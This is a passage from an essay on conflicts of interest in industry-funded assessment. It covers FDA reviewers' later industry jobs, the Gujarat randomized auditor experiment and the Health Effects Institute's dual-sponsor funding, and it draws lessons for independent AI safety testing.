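Fees don't address the conflict of interest of a reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. They reported in 2016 that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked for or advised the drug industry. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in Science that, of 16 medical reviewers who had worked on successful applications and then left the FDA, 11 had gone to work for or advise companies whose products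 they had recently regulated.

These are small groups, and a doctor who can assess cancer drugs has few other employers to choose from. Neither count shows that anyone approved a drug to get a job. A reviewer might even impress a future employer by being thorough, because companies want staff who can predict the FDA's objections.

Better evidence comes from the US patent office, where researchers can compare one examiner's decisions about many companies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. Nobody has shown the same at the FDA, where reviewers handle far fewer applications and work in teams. But the patent study suggests it is reasonable to worry that FDA reviewers might favor companies that could later hire them.

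Senior FDA officials also move between the agency and industry. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who had run the FDA's drug center, left in January 2025 and the next month became chief medical officer at Pfizer, where she had worked before joining the FDA. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on specific matters they handled themselves, but it generally lets them advise the same company behind the scenes. A complete ban on industry jobs would prevent this but make it harder to recruit doctors.

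### What the FDA used to keep quiet

The FDA has long published its reviews of the drugs it approves. Until recently it treated most rejection letters as confidential, so investors and patients usually had to rely on what the company told them.

Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the agency's rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases to see how much the companies left out. For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 13, the press release matched none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of those companies disclosed this in its press release.

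In July 2025 the FDA began publishing collections of these letters, with trade secrets removed. It could have done so much earlier without changing who paid for the reviews. Readers can learn far more about the agency's independence from the letters than from its financial accounts.

### An experiment on pollution auditors

The drug studies have to compare drugs that may differ in many ways. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had a better comparison because they chose by lottery which factories in Gujarat would get a different kind of audit.

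The High Court of Gujarat introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each year, a factory likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. The board had to recertify each audit team every two years, no auditor could work for a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

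Hardly anyone trusted the results. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board's staff barely looked at the reports because they assumed the numbers were wrong.

The economists worked with the board on a two-year trial at all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules:

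| | Ordinary audit | Experimental audit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
| Size of the fee | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges rechecked 20% of readings without warning |
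| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They could not audit these plants, so they had no business to win from them. Near the end of the trial they also took measurements at some of the plants under the ordinary audit system, to show how honestly auditors reported under it.

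### What the auditors had been reporting

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported false readings. For fine particles in boiler smoke, for example, ordinary auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously low.

Across all the pollutants, about 84% of readings in the ordinary audits met the standard, but the true figure was about 56% according to the colleges' measurements, so roughly a third of the reported passes were false.

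The experimental audits cut the rate of false passes by about 80%, from 29 to around five in every 100 readings. Some cheating continued, with auditors reporting 39% of the boiler readings as just below the limit when only 14% belonged there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the improvement held when they compared each firm only with itself, which is unusually direct support for structural distance. The same firm could report honestly on a plant the researchers had assigned to it and more flatteringly on a plant that had hired it.

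Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution. When the researchers measured it again about six months after the last audits, it had fallen by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary, so this is a modest drop for an average plant. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the board saves its harshest penalties for them.

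That second result depended on a regulator willing to act. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once, so plants had reason to fear more honest reports. A more honest report on an AI model might not change the developer's behaviour if nobody could order the developer to act on it.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes together. No group had randomly assigned auditors without the repeat checks, for example, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

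The researchers had a good reason to combine them, because each part covers a weakness in the others:

- If plants kept choosing their auditors, the repeat checks would do less good, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers.
- If the researchers assigned auditors but nobody checked their readings, a plant could pay its auditor on the side.
- If the fee stayed too low to cover real measurements, even an assigned auditor might make up the numbers.

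The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, and the researchers found signs that it improved reporting further. But they did not assign it at random, and the auditors might have become more accurate in the second year anyway as they got used to the checks.

Higher pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The flat fee was about 21,000 rupees more than the fee for an ordinary audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. The typical auditor could therefore have made more money by keeping the extra fee and inventing the readings. Fear of the repeat checks, or of losing future work, must also have influenced auditors.

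The experiment also did not test a pool of industry money. The researchers raised the funds, so plants in the treatment group got a free audit. A pool that plants had to pay into might work just as well if no plant could reduce its share or leave. But factory owners would have a reason to lobby for lower fees or fewer checks, which they didn't need to do when the researchers were paying. Gujarat made random assignment part of its official audit scheme in 2015.

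### A research institute with two sponsors

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) relies on industry money, but about half of its sponsors' interests conflict with the industry's. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution in the United States, set it up with vehicle makers in 1980. The two sides had been arguing about how exhaust affects health, and neither trusted research that the other had paid for. The first chairman, former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, served until 2001.

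HEI pays for studies and does not regulate anyone. HigherGov, a website that copies federal spending records, describes how it works in an entry on its latest EPA grant:

1. HEI writes a five-year plan after consulting the EPA, the companies and others.
2. It invites researchers to compete for money, about once a year.
3. Outside scientists assess the proposals, and HEI's research committee picks the ones to fund. The board of directors checks the whole process before it approves them.
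4. The research committee oversees the studies while they are under way.
5. A separate review committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
6. HEI publishes the study and the commentary together.

The separate review committee matters because the people who chose a study may not want to admit that it went badly. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 20 members across the two committees, all from universities and none serving on both.

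Sponsors can therefore help choose the subjects, but they can't pick the scientists or stop a report. A company that expected bad news about one chemical could still ask HEI to spend its limited money on another, and no finished report would show this. Consulting both sponsors reduces the risk, since the EPA can ask for the study that a company would prefer to avoid.

### The reanalysis of 2000

HEI's best-known test came after the EPA set its first limits on very fine airborne particles in 1997. The agency had relied heavily on two studies. One followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The other used the American Cancer Society's records of more than 500,000 people.

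Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the results and demanded the underlying data. The Harvard researchers behind the six-city study had promised participants confidentiality, so they did not want to hand over the records. They asked HEI to organise an independent check instead.

HEI chose a team that had not worked on either study, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared samples of the data with the original records, repeated the calculations, and found that the result persisted when it analysed the figures in many other ways. The six-city estimate came out at 28% instead of 26%, and the results from the larger study hardly changed.

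The report, published in 2000, was bad news for companies that had hoped to weaken the limits, including some in the industry that provided half of HEI's funding. The EPA may not have welcomed all of it either, because Krewski's team found that sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, was also linked to deaths, and that accounting for it weakened the link between fine particles and deaths.

It was a less severe test of HEI's independence than it might seem, because any clear answer would have pleased one sponsor and annoyed the other. The sponsors' opposing interests also gave HEI a reason to make its methods convincing to both, which is the strength of the design.

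HEI has also published results that suited industry. In 2002, researchers it funded discovered that the settings of a common statistics program had inflated their estimates of how many people die on days with more pollution. HEI published the corrected figures in 2003. The main estimate was about a third lower, which gave opponents of tighter rules a useful argument.

Some findings in HEI's more recent reports also favor industry, while others do not. A study it published in 2025 found that national limits on exhaust had probably led to healthier births, while local schemes to reduce traffic jams had done little. Another concluded that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. HEI lists ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute as supporters, although the EPA paid for much of its energy research.

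HEI has an easier job than an AI safety institute in one respect. It studies the effects of pollution in general and doesn't test one manufacturer's cars against another's, so no single company stands to lose sales because of a report. Volkswagen is one of HEI's sponsors, but HEI was never responsible for detecting emissions cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for another organisation, took the measurements that led to the exposure of Volkswagen's cheating in 2015.

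### HEI's money in 2026

The balance between the two sponsors has become less secure. These figures come from the Health Effects Institute's accounts:

| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
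| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

The EPA still supplied more than half of the total in 2025, but it supplied less of the money for HEI's original work on air pollution. If all the industry money went to that work, industry's share of the two sponsors' contributions rose from 55% to 70% in a year. The fall in the EPA's share may be partly due to timing, since one EPA grant was ending and the next had not begun. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received, which left it with $5.9 million in reserve.

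HigherGov reports that the new EPA grant is worth $15 million over the five years to August 2030. That averages $3 million a year, less than the EPA provided in 2024 but more than in 2025. The EPA committed the full amount at the start, so HEI doesn't have to win it again every year. The grant could still be cancelled, though, as the Trump administration cancelled many other EPA grants in 2025.

The EPA's budget is also under pressure. President Trump proposed to cut it by half for 2026, but Congress cut it by 4%, according to Healthy Schools Network's *EPA’s School Environment Health Program Supported by Congress*. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a further cut of 20%, or about $1.8 billion. None of these figures is specific to HEI, but an EPA with less money would find it harder to match the companies' funding when the grant runs out.

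A change in the EPA's aims might do HEI more damage than a funding cut. The federal record lists the new grant under three of the agency's goals: clean air, land and water; American "energy dominance"; and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". HEI's design depends on a public sponsor that wants to know what harm pollution does. If the EPA came to share the car makers' interest in weaker rules, half of HEI's money would still be public, but both sponsors would want the same findings.

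### Which of the payer's powers each arrangement removes

| Arrangement | Can the payer choose the assessor? | Can it change or stop the payments? | Can it control publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA fees | No | One company cannot, but the industry renegotiates every five years | Not for approvals; the FDA kept most rejections confidential until 2025 |
| Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Yes | Yes | The regulator gets the report, but the plant can shop for a flattering one |
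| Experimental audits in Gujarat | No | No | No, although the reports go to the regulator and not to the public |
| HEI | No | Yes | No |

The payer's choice of assessor looks like the most dangerous of these powers. Gujarat's ordinary auditors falsified reports for the clients who hired them, even though they had to send those reports to a regulator that could close a factory. Neither the FDA nor HEI lets its funders choose the assessor, and both have published conclusions that cost those funders money.

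HEI shows that an assessor can survive on voluntary payments, but AI testers would lack its broad funding. Its 2025 report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers among its sponsors, and the government also pays a large share, so HEI could probably manage if one company left in anger. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning probably could not, so it would need compulsory fees much more than HEI does.

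Compulsory fees still have to be set, and the FDA's experience suggests that the companies paying them will ask for something in return whenever the law comes up for renewal. A government could reduce their bargaining power by making the levy permanent, or by promising to cover any shortfall from taxes during negotiations. It could also keep deadlines and test methods out of the negotiations and let companies comment on them in public like anyone else.

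Gujarat's repeat measurements might be the most useful part to copy. A second team could retest one in five AI models, without telling the first team which ones, and publish any large differences. The second team would need the same access as the first, including to versions of the models with the safeguards removed. In Gujarat, the pollution board wrote to the plants to tell them that the new rules applied to them. But if access is voluntary, an AI developer that has just received a good report would have little reason to agree to another test.
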